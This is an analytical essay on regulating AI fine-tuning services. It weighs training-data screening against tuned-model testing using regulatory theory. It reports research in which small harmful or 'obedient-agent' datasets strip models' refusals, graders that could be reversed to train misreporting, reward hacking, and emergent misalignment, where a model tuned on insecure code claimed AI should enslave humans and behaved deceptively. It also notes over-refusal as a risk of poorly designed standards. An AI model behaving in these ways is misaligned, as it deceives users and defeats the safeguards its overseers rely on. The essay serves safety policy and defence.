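# Screening Training Data or Testing Tuned Models: How to Govern Fine-Tuning Services

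## What a fine-tuning service does and where it can be checked

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Companies use it to give a general-purpose chatbot a house style, a fixed output format or better results on a narrow task. A fine-tuning service sells this training. The customer, a person or an organization, submits examples. The provider, the company that runs the service, trains an existing model (the base model) on them and usually hosts the result (the tuned model). A job is one run of this process, from submitted dataset to tuned model.

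Base models normally come with safety training, so they refuse, for instance, to help plan a crime. Fine-tuning can weaken or change that behavior, sometimes without the customer intending it. A provider can check the submitted data for problems, normally before training starts (data screening), or check the tuned model, normally before the customer can use it (model testing). A regulator can require either check or both.

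### What one row of data does

A training file is a list of sample conversations, one per line. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the guide to tuning on its Foundry platform, includes a sample file for a chatbot called Clippy. Each line holds an instruction that Clippy is factual but sarcastic, a user's question, and the answer the customer wants the model to give. For a question about the biggest ocean, that answer is "The Pacific Ocean. It's not like it's a small pond or anything."

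During training, the service gives the model the instruction and the question and measures the probability the model assigns to each successive word of the sample answer. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the sample answer slightly more likely. A single row has almost no effect. Microsoft requires at least 10 rows and warns that even 10 will have little noticeable effect, while OpenAI reports improvements with 50 to 100. After enough rows, and usually several passes through the file, the tuned model is sarcastic about rivers and composers that appear nowhere in the data. The customer pays for this generalization, but it also makes a dataset hard to judge by reading, because the pattern the model learns may not be evident in any single row.

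Another, smaller problem with reading the file is that the model may not be trained on every answer in it. Microsoft lets a customer give individual answers in a conversation a weight of 0, and training then uses those answers only as context.

### A job from upload to use

A fine-tuning job begins when the customer uploads a file of training data. Microsoft's service first checks that the file has the right format and encoding and is smaller than 512 MB. The content is then screened; OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes an automated screening at the start of the job, and a file that passes can go into later jobs without delay. Training takes minutes to hours, and a sample job record in OpenAI's documentation shows about 15 minutes from creation to completion. After training, OpenAI scores the tuned model in 13 categories of harm and blocks its release if too many answers fail in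 any one category. A model that passes gets an identifier, and the customer's software calls it on the provider's servers just as it would call the base model.

Services save checkpoints, which are usable copies of the model from partway through training, and a customer may prefer one of these to the final version. Testing only the final version would miss them. Microsoft and OpenAI both run safety evaluations on the checkpoint that a paused job leaves behind. Customers can also fine-tune an already tuned model in another job. A provider that screens each file separately then never examines the two datasets together, whereas a test of the last model at least examines their combined effect.

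The published workflows include no step for a regulator to carry out. A regulator can obtain the records that the provider has kept and is willing or obliged to hand over, and it can query a released model if it has access.

| Stage | Customer | Provider | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Knows the data and its purpose | Has the file, but only the customer's word on its purpose | Nothing by default |
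| Data check | Learns whether the file passed | Has the flagged rows and the screening rule | The provider's records, on request |
| Training | Watches progress figures | Has the settings, the weights and all checkpoints | Nothing by default |
| Model check | Learns which categories failed | Has the test questions, answers and thresholds | The provider's records, on request |
| Release | Gets an identifier or a copy of the weights | Knows which version went out | Can query the model, given access |
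| Use | Sees its own traffic | Can see traffic on its own servers, within its privacy terms; sees nothing after a download | Little beyond what the public sees |

The provider has the fullest view in nearly every row, which is the practical reason for putting duties on it. But it doesn't know the customer's purpose. For example, a set of answers explaining how fraud works could train an assistant that detects fraud or one that helps people commit it.

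### Training on scores

Everything so far describes supervised fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies the answers. Direct preference optimization, a related method, uses rows that pair a preferred answer with a rejected one. In both methods, the file contains what the model is being taught, even if it is hard to see.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer instead submits prompts and a grader, a rule or program that turns any answer into a number. For each prompt, the service has the model produce several answers, runs the grader on them, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In OpenAI's example, a model fills in security questionnaires for a fictional company. One row of the data file contains a question about whether the company has a dedicated security team, along with the reference answers, the label "yes" and a short explanation. The scoring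 rule is stored separately, in the job's settings. Half the score depends on whether the model's label matches the reference, and the other half on a second model's rating of the explanation.

If a customer reversed both halves, so that mismatches and bad explanations earned the points, the same file would train the model to misreport the company's security. Rows also don't have to include reference answers. A file containing only prompts about handling angry callers could be used with a grader that rewards patience or one that rewards threats, and data screening that checks only the prompts cannot distinguish the two jobs.

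A rule on data screening would therefore have to count the grader as data, and a grader is harder to inspect than a list of conversations. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* describes graders that customers write as custom code or as instructions to a judge model, so the inspector has to predict how the code or judge will score answers that do not exist yet. Even a correct reading may not be enough, since OpenAI warns that a model can learn to "reward hack" a grader by finding answers that score well without being right. OpenAI also notes that the method cannot teach a task on which the model never succeeds, because there is then nothing to reward. By the same logic, a grader can only amplify bad behavior that the model already shows occasionally, which helps the defender a little.

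Distillation raises a milder version of the problem. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a form of distillation in which the customer submits a dataset and picks a larger "teacher" model, which generates the answers used to train the smaller one. Those answers do not exist when the customer uploads the dataset, so a complete data check would have to run again after the teacher has generated them.

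### How to measure a check

A check can miss a harmful job or flag a harmless one. Suppose a check gives ten jobs, five harmful and five harmless, suspicion scores from 0 to 100. The harmful jobs get 95, 90, 80, 70 and 30, and the harmless ones get 75, 40, 20, 10 and 5. If the provider flags everything above 60, it misses the harmful job that scored 30 and flags the harmless one that scored 75.

The check then flags four of the five harmful jobs, so its detection rate, the share of harmful jobs it flags, is 80%. It also flags the harmless job that scored 75, which makes its false positive rate, the share of harmless jobs it flags, 20%. If the provider lowers the threshold to 25, the check flags all five harmful jobs but also two harmless ones, so the detection rate rises to 100% and the false positive rate to 40%. A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, because a check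 that flagged every job would also have a detection rate of 100%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful job scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The five harmful and five harmless jobs in the example form 25 pairs. The harmful jobs at 95, 90 and 80 outrank all five harmless ones, the job at 70 outranks four and the job at 30 outranks three, which makes 22 of 25, or 0.88. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect check would get 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods, but a provider has to choose a threshold, and two methods with equal AUROCs can perform very differently at the low false positive rates that a busy service needs.

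In practice, presumably far fewer than half of jobs are harmful. If 10 jobs in 1,000 are harmful, a check with the first pair of rates catches 8 of them and also flags 198 harmless jobs, so only about 4% of the jobs it flags are harmful. A service can handle many jobs. OpenAI launched self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and by April 2024 thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models on its service.

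### The market in December 2026

That service is now closing. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one. On July 2, it also stopped accepting them from organizations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, no customer will be able to create jobs. Tuned models run only as long as their base models do, so tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop running on January 14, 2027.

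OpenAI's public timeline gives no reason for closing self-serve fine-tuning. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), an article for the software vendor Tessl, quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer base models follow instructions much better and that prompting has become cheaper and faster, leaving fewer uses for fine-tuning. The quoted passages do not mention safety, so the closure should not be taken as evidence about whether providers can police fine-tuning.

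Other large providers still offer fine-tuning, and one of them, Microsoft, still trains OpenAI's models. Microsoft Foundry offers supervised tuning of the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families and reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini, a reasoning model, along with several open-weight models in preview. In May 2026 Microsoft added reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 with gated access. Under Microsoft's mid-2026 retirement schedule, training of GPT-4.1 will end no earlier than April 14, 2027, three months after OpenAI switches off its own tuned copies. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, davevoutila (2026) counted hundreds of customers and trillions of tokens for tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

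Amazon's Bedrock offers fine-tuning for Amazon's own Nova models, a range of Meta's Llama models and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, according to AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. Google made supervised tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on November 20, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The closed models available for tuning tend to be older or smaller than their makers' best. Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024, and Google released several Gemini 4 models in the same month it opened tuning for 3.8 Flash. That gap limits what a badly tuned closed model could do, but it doesn't apply to open-weight models.

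For a rule-maker, the more important difference between services is whether the customer can take the weights away. Google offers both arrangements. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes a procedure in which a job on a Gemini model returns an endpoint, a network address on Google's servers. A job on an open model such as Llama, Qwen or Google's own Gemma puts the weights in the customer's storage, and the customer may deploy them anywhere. Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines, goes furthest. Its *Manage Checkpoints* guide shows customers how to export weights from their own training code, download them and publish them on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Microsoft's guide describes deploying models inside Foundry and copying checkpoints between Foundry accounts. AWS's Bedrock guide does not address downloads.

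A provider that hosts the tuned model can retest it later, monitor how people use it and withdraw it. Once the weights are exported, the provider can do none of this, and the new owner can train them further on private hardware. Any model test therefore has to happen before the export. On Tinker, the customer's code can request an export partway through training, so a check at the end of the job would come too late.

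The market also makes it harder to assign responsibility. When a bank tunes GPT-4.1 on Foundry, the bank chooses the data, Microsoft runs the job, and OpenAI has built the model and its original safeguards. A rule could bind any of them, and it could prescribe the steps of a check or only the result that a tuned model must achieve. Should a rule require someone to inspect the data or the tuned model, and who should be held responsible?

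## Rules about means and rules about results

Regulators of factories, food and buildings had to choose between prescribing steps and prescribing results long before fine-tuning services existed. Scholars of regulation have sorted such rules into a few kinds and worked out, mostly in theory, where each kind should succeed.

### Three kinds of rule

Brush beside a railroad track can catch fire or block the view. A regulator could order railroads to mow it every spring, which would be a design standard, a rule that prescribes the means. Or the regulator could set a performance standard, which specifies the outcome and leaves the measures to the regulated party. For example, it could require railroads to keep vegetation at least three feet from the track, whether by mowing, spraying or paving. This definition of a performance standard and the three-foot example come from *Performance-Based Regulation*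 (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003).

A regulator could also order each railroad to survey its lines, decide where brush is dangerous, write a plan for dealing with it and keep records. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) named this approach in *Management-Based Regulation*. They distinguish rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator intervenes. Management-based rules apply to planning, design standards (which they call technology-based) apply to the work itself, and performance standards apply to its results, such as smoke or injuries.

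Meat inspection is one of their examples of a management-based rule. US inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, but this "poke and sniff" method is poor at finding microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture added a system called hazard analysis and critical control points. Each plant has to map its process, list what could go wrong at every stage, pick the points where it can control a hazard, and set a limit for each point. It then monitors those limits and records what it does when it exceeds one. The plan doesn't need advance approval, but inspectors can read the records and take samples. The plant breaks the rule if its plan falls short or if it ships contaminated meat. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals is much weaker. Firms that use large quantities must write a plan for using less and have a state-authorized planner certify it, but they don't have to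 carry it out.

The boundaries between these kinds of rules are unclear. The three-foot limit on vegetation leaves a railroad little to decide except how to cut it. A looser rule that vegetation must not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility gives the railroad more freedom, but the inspector must then judge what a hazard is. A performance standard can also be so narrow that only one method satisfies it. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, cites a court that saw little difference between requiring that a driver be able to see in the dark and requiring lights.

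### Narrow and broad rules

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, published a study of high-hazard industries in 2018. Its chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* sorts rules by whether they require particular means or results, and also by how much of the problem they cover. A narrow ("micro") rule targets one contributor to a problem. US vehicle safety standards work this way, with hundreds of separate requirements for lights, brakes and other features. A broad ("macro") rule targets the problem itself. US fuel economy rules, for example, set an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet without specifying the weight or engine of each car.

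In this scheme, a design standard is a narrow rule about means, and a typical performance standard is a narrow rule about ends, such as a requirement that an electrical part pass a shock test. Management-based rules are broad rules about means, since they govern how a firm manages itself without requiring any particular valve or alarm. Broad rules about ends include the duty to keep a workplace free of recognized hazards, and liability for oil spills. They leave nearly everything to the firm until something goes wrong, so a firm that expects no accident, or expects bankruptcy to cap its losses, may take too few precautions.

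The National Academies classify a requirement to take certain measurements as a rule about means, and a requirement to pass a test as a rule about ends. They also warn that some professionals call rules "performance-based" when the rules only require firms to have a management system, so it helps to check whether an AI policy with that label requires any result.

### Two plants and a common limit

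A simple example illustrates the economic argument for performance standards. Suppose two plants each emit 300 tons of a pollutant a year, and a regulator wants each to cut that to 200. Plant A can switch to a cleaner fuel for $10 per ton cut. Plant B cannot switch, and its cheapest option is a scrubber, a device that cleans the exhaust, at $50 per ton. A scrubber would also cost plant A $50 per ton.

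If the regulator mandates scrubbers, each plant spends $5,000 to cut 100 tons, for a total of $10,000. If the regulator instead limits each plant to 200 tons, plant A switches fuel for $1,000 and plant B installs a scrubber for $5,000, so the air is just as clean for a total of $6,000. The regulator doesn't need to know that plant A has a cheaper option, and plant B has a reason to look for something better than a scrubber, which would be pointless under the mandate.

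A common limit still wastes money, as Lori Bennear and Cary Coglianese explain in *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, an essay for The Regulatory Review. If plant A can cut 200 tons at the same price, it could do all the work for $2,000. A tax on each ton, or permits that the plants can trade, would push them toward that outcome. A single pass mark for all tuned models would have the same weakness wherever passing is much harder for some customers than for others. A bank training a fraud detector on data full of fraud might pay a lot to reach a score that a company tuning a sarcastic chatbot reaches at no extra cost.

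The history of American sulfur dioxide rules roughly fits the example. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (Carrigan and Harrington, 2015) describes how a 1977 law required new coal plants to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the gas. This gave plants a reason to make scrubbers cheaper but not more effective. In 1990 Congress set up tradable permits to cut emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. Utilities then bought more low-sulfur coal, and scrubbers got better at removing sulfur. But the law also made every utility install costly equipment that measured its emissions continuously, and it imposed stiff penalties on violators. Letting utilities choose how to cut emissions depended on reliable measurements at every plant, and no one has a comparable way to measure the harm that a tuned model does.

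There is little evidence beyond such cases. A 1993 presidential order told US agencies to specify performance objectives where feasible, and later administrations kept it. But Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead searched the literature and asked colleagues around the world for a systematic comparison of performance standards with other kinds of rule, and found none. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, still considered the case for performance standards largely theoretical. Montgomery and colleagues could add only a few studies. One of these, on US rules for the content of gasoline, found that letting refiners choose how to comply did not reduce ozone pollution. The arithmetic in the two-plant example is correct, but it assumes that someone can measure the tons.

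### When prescribing the means is better

Under a design standard, a firm knows exactly what to do and an inspector knows exactly what to check, such as whether a scrubber is installed. Small firms in particular may prefer this to searching for their own solution, and Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead report that many inspectors are more comfortable with a checklist than with judging how well a facility performs. They suggest that design standards may be the better choice when the risk is high and a known technology works well.

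The argument for rules about means is strongest where nobody can observe the result in time. A regulator can check a smokestack monitor every hour, but can't wait for nuclear meltdowns or tanker spills to judge whether safety measures work. A performance standard for such events has to rely on a prediction, usually from a computer model whose inputs someone must choose. One participant at the workshop behind the 2003 article worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm chooses and interprets its data so that its plans look safe. Even with ordinary pollution, a regulator may be able to observe the equipment but not the emissions. Montero (2005), in *Pollution markets with imperfectly observed emissions*, shows that in that case uniform standards can lead to lower emissions than tradable permits.

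Performance standards can go wrong even when measurement is easy, if the test leaves out something that matters. Coglianese's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* gives the example of American medicine bottles. Regulators required containers that children could not open. Manufacturers complied, but adults also struggled to open the bottles and left the caps off, which raised the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to add a requirement that adults be able to open them. A standard for tuned models that counted only harmful answers could have a similar effect. Providers could meet it by making models refuse too much, and frustrated customers could switch to open-weight models that they tune themselves without checks. Coglianese also warns that firms may satisfy a test while defeating its purpose, or cheat outright, as Volkswagen did when it evaded diesel emissions standards for seven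 years.

A less visible weakness of design standards is that a firm can comply fully without anyone knowing how much the standard improves safety. Several workshop participants called prescriptive rules a "fig leaf" for this reason. If providers had to screen every training file, each could show that it had done so, but the share of harmful jobs that got through could remain unknown.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

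The best-known failure of a performance regime involved houses in New Zealand. The country passed a new Building Act in 1991 and replaced its prescriptive rules with a performance-based code, which took effect on January 1, 1993. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the purpose was to make building more innovative and efficient, and so help the wider economy.

Builders did innovate, according to a 2003 study by the political scientist Peter May that Carrigan and Harrington summarize. The builders tried new and cheaper materials, notably in condominiums, but neither they nor the regulators had enough experience to know whether those materials would keep water out. Water got into the structure of several thousand homes and multi-unit buildings, leaving them at risk of collapse. Easton's *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* gives cost estimates from NZ$11.3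 billion, about 6% of the country's annual output, to NZ$33 billion. The high figure assumes that 110,000 dwellings need $300,000 of work each.

It is less clear how much of this to blame on performance standards. According to Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, earlier reviews blamed the performance-based law itself. Montgomery and colleagues report that May concluded flexibility led to worse results because the regime lacked sufficient accountability. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation*, a chapter on the same case, points to the local authorities that ran the system. Too little information about failures flowed back from them to the people who could have changed the rules, and it was unclear who was supposed to investigate. In 2004, New Zealand replaced the failed regime with one that *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a thesis on the episode,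 describes as more conservative but still performance-based.

The accounts that stress missing experience and weak feedback seem the most useful here, because they explain why the problem could spread for so long. A builder could get approval for a wall that would rot later, and no one was keeping track of the walls that rotted. Dropping performance standards would not by itself fix this lack of feedback. *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (May, 2007), which also covered rules about management systems, found shortfalls in accountability in food and nuclear safety as well.

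Fine-tuning has some of the same features. Providers keep adding training methods with little track record. A tuned model can also pass its tests before release and misbehave months later on a kind of request that no tester tried. If the customer has downloaded the weights, the provider will probably never find out.

### Where data screening and model testing fit

Data screening is roughly a design standard, and model testing a performance standard. The match is inexact because a regulator can write either check into several kinds of rule.

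| Duty on the provider | Kind of rule | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Run a specified screening program on every training file | Design standard | How many harmful jobs get through |
| Use any screen that catches a set share of the harmful files in an official sample | Performance standard for the screen | Whether real harmful files resemble the sample |
| Test every tuned model and record the scores | Design standard | What happens after a bad score |
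| Release no tuned model that misses a pass mark | Performance standard based on a proxy | Whether the score tracks harm in use |
| Identify the service's risks, choose controls and document them | Management-based rule | Which checks the provider runs |
| Pay for harm that a tuned model causes | Broad rule about ends | Everything before the harm occurs |

A plain duty to screen data is a design standard for the provider, which must screen the data regardless of what the screening achieves. For the customer, the duty is a limit on inputs, like a cap on the sulfur in coal, because the customer may write any conversations it likes as long as the file passes. Such a cap only indirectly controls the result the regulator cares about, which for coal is air quality.

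How much that distance matters depends on how well the input predicts the result. Coglianese and Lazer give carbon dioxide as a case where it hardly matters. The fuel a plant burns determines how much it emits, so a regulator can measure the fuel instead of the emissions. If a training file predicted the tuned model's behavior as reliably, screening the data would be as good as measuring the result, and it could be done before any money is spent on training. There are already reasons to doubt that it does, because what a model learns may not be evident in any single row and, in reinforcement fine-tuning, also depends on the grader.

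Testing the tuned model comes closer to measuring harm than screening the training data does, but it still doesn't measure harm directly. The tester scores the model's answers to a limited set of questions. Customers will ask other questions, and harm depends on what people do with the answers, which the score cannot reflect. So even a mandatory test with a strict pass mark is only partly a rule about results. In the National Academies' terms, it is a narrow rule about ends, like a shock test for an electrical part. But engineers understand electric shocks much better than anyone understands how test answers relate to harm in use.

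Many proposals for mandatory testing leave out the pass mark, which makes them design standards rather than performance standards. Montgomery and colleagues adopt an older analysis by Hemenway that divides a performance standard into a requirement (what the product must do), a criterion (how well) and a test (how to find out). Their example of a missing criterion is a US commercial spaceflight rule that requires crew members to demonstrate that they can withstand the stresses of the flight, but doesn't specify how many trials count as a demonstration or how often they have to succeed. A duty to "evaluate tuned models for safety" has the same gap, because a provider could get a terrible score, file it and release the model without breaking the rule.

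OpenAI already sets its own thresholds for the tuned models it releases. A law that required every provider to set a threshold but let each one choose the number would be a management-based rule, and it would be only as strict as the numbers providers chose.

Regulators can also combine these kinds of rule. US railroad rules require passenger cars to have an energy-absorbing design and also set how much energy the cars must absorb in crash tests. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead also describe equivalency clauses, which let a firm skip a prescribed method if it shows that another works as well. A rule for fine-tuning services could require data screening by default and excuse any provider whose model tests catch at least as many harmful jobs as screening would. Someone would then have to run both methods on the same jobs and compare their detection rates at similar false positive rates.

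The kind of rule also affects whom it should bind. A pass mark makes sense only for a party that can change the score or stop the release. When the bank tunes GPT-4.1 on Microsoft's service, Microsoft can withhold the tuned model and the bank can change its data, but OpenAI takes no part in the job. This suggests that any duty to test should fall on Microsoft. A duty to declare what the model is for should fall on the bank instead, since Microsoft has no independent way to know.

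### What each kind of rule needs

Coglianese and Lazer base the choice of rule on two conditions. Performance standards are workable if the regulator can measure the result, or a closely correlated proxy, at reasonable cost. Design standards are workable if the regulated firms resemble one another and use technology that changes little over time. If both conditions hold, the regulator can use either kind of standard. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for management-based rules when neither condition holds, because the regulator can then neither check the result nor name a method that suits every firm.

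Fine-tuning services all take in a file, train a model and release it, but their jobs range from sarcastic chatbots to models that fill in security questionnaires, and the technology keeps changing. This variety and change count against any rule that names a particular screening program, which could be obsolete before the regulator finishes writing the rule.

A duty to screen data could still work if the data in harmful jobs shares recognizable features, and if a screen can detect them without flagging so many harmless jobs that providers start ignoring the flags. The screen would also have to work on training methods and disguises its designers had not seen. High detection rates on familiar kinds of harmful data would be weak support for a mandate. It would be much more informative to learn that screens catch new kinds, which would support a mandate, or that the files for some harmful jobs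 pass every screen, which would count against one.

A pass mark for tuned models is useful only if models that pass cause less harm in use than models that fail. The test must also be hard for a dangerous model to pass, and providers must be able to afford to run it on every job. The result has to come early enough to act on. A provider cannot withdraw a model once a customer has downloaded its weights, so a regulator might reasonably require a stricter pass mark for downloadable models, or data screening as well.

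Management-based rules don't require an agreed screen or score, but they need a regulator who can tell a good plan from a bad one and check that the provider follows it. The provider also has to want the plan to work, or face penalties if it doesn't. Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concluded that such approaches can yield real improvements, but that the improvements aren't large or reliable enough to make these approaches the main form of environmental protection. The National Academies observe that regulators tend to combine requirements for management systems with narrower rules aimed at particular sources of risk. For fine-tuning, those narrower rules would have to cover the data, the tuned model or both, so regulators would still need to know how well data screening and model testing each work.

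## Screening the training data

A provider that screens data has to judge from a file of sample conversations whether a model trained on them will be safe to release. The checks that providers describe publicly mostly test for harmful text. These checks catch some dangerous files, but harmless-looking text can also make a model unsafe, so researchers have begun to build screens that estimate how the data will change the model.

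### How providers check a file

Microsoft has published the most detail. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes how the check worked when GPT-4o and GPT-4 were the most advanced models a customer could tune. While the service imports a file, a program scans it for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds any of these above a set severity, the job fails before training starts, and the customer pays nothing. The customer receives a message listing the categories that failed, with instructions to fix the data and try again.

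The severity scale is presumably the one in Microsoft's content filter, which screens ordinary chatbot traffic for the same kinds of harm. The filter grades text in each category as safe, low, medium or high. Text about a dangerous subject can still be safe, and Microsoft gives that rating to journalistic, scientific and medical writing about self-harm or violence. The "low" level includes stereotyping, offensive language and mild depictions in games or literature. In describing the data check, Microsoft doesn't say which level makes a file fail. Customers cannot change the cut-off, even if Microsoft has let them adjust the content filter on their deployed models.

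The program seems to grade a file row by row. In a question on Microsoft's support forum, *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) quoted a rejection message with a count of 70 for violence and a space for the line numbers of sample rows. The message was about the validation file, which holds the examples a customer sets aside to measure progress, so the check covers more than the rows the model learns from. Ayala's organization needed the violent examples to train a classifier, which shows that a screen for harmful text can also stop a harmless job.

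After grading the rows, the provider needs a rule for deciding from the grades whether to accept the file. Rejecting every file with even one flagged row would be impractical. If the program wrongly flags one harmless row in 1,000, the provider would reject about 63% of harmless files with 1,000 rows.

OpenAI appears to tolerate a few violating examples. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quoted a message that gave the reason as either "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or an attempt to create a model whose outputs would violate them. The customer also reported that OpenAI's public moderation model had flagged none of the rows, even at a very low threshold, and that OpenAI had accepted the same file for fine-tuning GPT-3.5. This is only one complaint, but it suggests that OpenAI's screen for newer models checks for more than its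 public moderation model does. The company has explained little about the screen. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* covers the tests of the tuned model in detail but doesn't mention a data check.

Screens like these are good at stopping overtly harmful data, and tuning on such data is the easiest way to undo a model's safety training. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat on 10 explicitly harmful examples. Both models then complied with most harmful requests, according to a policy brief on the work from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). Tuning GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's service cost $0.20. The tuned model became more willing to help with bombs and malware, although none of the 10 examples had taught it those tasks.

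A moderation filter is likely to catch a file in which every row is openly harmful. It does so before training, so there is no dangerous model for the customer to download or an insider to steal. But the filter has to cover the right harms. A file of phishing emails, for example, could pass a check limited to Microsoft's four categories of violence, sex, hate and self-harm.

### Reading a sample of the dataset

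A program that grades rows separately cannot detect a pattern spread across them. Suppose a customer submits 1,000 conversations in which the model praises every business plan a user proposes. Any one answer could be fair, since some plans are good. Only a reader who compares many rows would notice that the model never disagrees.

An AI model can do this reading. It samples rows, notes any patterns, searches the rest of the file for similar cases and writes a summary. The same model or another one then uses the summary to judge the dataset. Sampling makes this practical for long files, but the sample may miss the bad rows.

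If a share p of the rows is bad, a randomly chosen row is harmless with probability 1 − p, and all n rows in a random sample are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The sample therefore includes at least one bad row with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If 1% of rows are bad, a random sample of 100 rows includes at least one bad row 63% of the time, and a sample of 300 does so 95% of the time.

| Share of bad rows | 100 rows read | 300 rows read | 1,000 rows read |
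|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

The formula assumes a very large file. In a file of 1,000 rows with 10 bad ones, a sample of 100 has a slightly higher chance of including a bad row, 65%. A 95% chance takes a sample of about 3/p rows, where p is the share of bad rows, or about 3,000 rows if one in 1,000 is bad. A rule that required providers to "review a sample" without setting a size would therefore do little to ensure that they find bad rows.

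The reader also has to recognize bad rows. If it recognizes only half of them, the effective p is half as large, and the chance of catching at least one in 300 rows falls from 95% to 78%. A summary of what the file is mostly about can also easily leave out a few odd rows. If no row looks bad to the reader, a larger sample of the same kind of data may not help.

### Ordinary data that weakens refusals

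Qi and colleagues also wrote rows that contained nothing explicitly harmful but taught the model to think of itself as a completely obedient agent. Stanford HAI notes that content moderation tools did not flag these rows, but training on them also undermined the models' refusals. The team then tried popular public datasets of everyday instructions and answers, with no hostile intent. Several of these also made the models comply with significantly more harmful requests.

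Those models are now old, but later work supports the same conclusion. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, describe the loss of safety features as a known effect of fine-tuning, even on data without harmful content. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, an April 2026 analysis of 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, found large changes in safety after harmless fine-tuning, with models frequently improving on one safety benchmark and getting worse on another. A data screen would therefore have to predict several effects, some in opposite directions, and a single safety score for a file could hide the one that matters.

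*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) looks for an explanation in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer, or successive stage of computation, produces as the model processes text. It compares the activations of Llama3-8B before and after tuning on ordinary data. Harmful and harmless prompts still produced clearly different activations after tuning, so the model could apparently still tell them apart. But its activations on harmful prompts had shifted toward the pattern associated with complying, meaning it had become more likely to fulfill harmful requests.

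The screen, also called DataShield, uses this finding to score rows before training. It starts with a small set of harmful prompts, each with one answer that complies and one that refuses. It subtracts the average activations for the refusals from the average for the compliant answers to get a "compliance direction". DataShield then estimates how far each training row would move the model in that direction. The provider can drop the highest-scoring rows and train on the rest.

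The direction is clearer in some layers than in others, so DataShield first picks the layer where the difference between compliant answers and refusals accounts for the largest share of the variation in activations. Suppose that in one layer three compliant answers score 8, 9 and 10 along the direction and three refusals score 0, 1 and 2. The gap between the groups then accounts for 96% of the variation. If the compliant answers in another layer score 4, 6 and 8 and the refusals 2, 4 and 6, the groups overlap and the gap accounts for only 27%.

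Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two public datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. They report that the method separates rows that damage safety from rows that mostly preserve it, while standard toxicity filters, including OpenAI's moderation tool, miss the damaging ones. Open-ended questions did more damage than other kinds, and their answers tended to be longer.

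A provider could run such a screen because it has the weights and can read the activations. A regulator would find it hard to write the screen into a rule. The scores depend on the base model, so a file would need new scores for each model a customer might tune, and a list of forbidden content could not replace them. There is also no obvious cut-off, since according to the team every row contributes to the shift, some more than others. A customer who wants a model that writes long answers to open-ended questions may need many of the rows that DataShield would remove.

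### Narrow flaws and broad misbehavior

Besides making a model refuse less, tuning data can make it misbehave in conversations where nobody asked it to. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but in conversations unrelated to code it also said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. On a selected set of non-coding questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning at odds with what its developers intended.

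Researchers now use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behavior that appears after training on narrowly flawed data. Microsoft's harm categories would not catch the insecure code, but a program that scans code for security holes would. In one control experiment, however, the team kept the insecure code and changed the users' requests so that each user asked for it for a computer security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, even though a scan of the answers alone would have flagged both datasets equally.

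*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) later offered an explanation, linking the effect to patterns in the model's activations that correspond to misaligned characters, or personas. A model learns to imitate many sorts of people from the text it first trains on. Examples in which it gives users dangerous code without telling them fit a malicious or careless character, and training on them appears to strengthen that character in general. Writing flawed code for a student who asked for it is helpful, so those examples don't strengthen a bad character.

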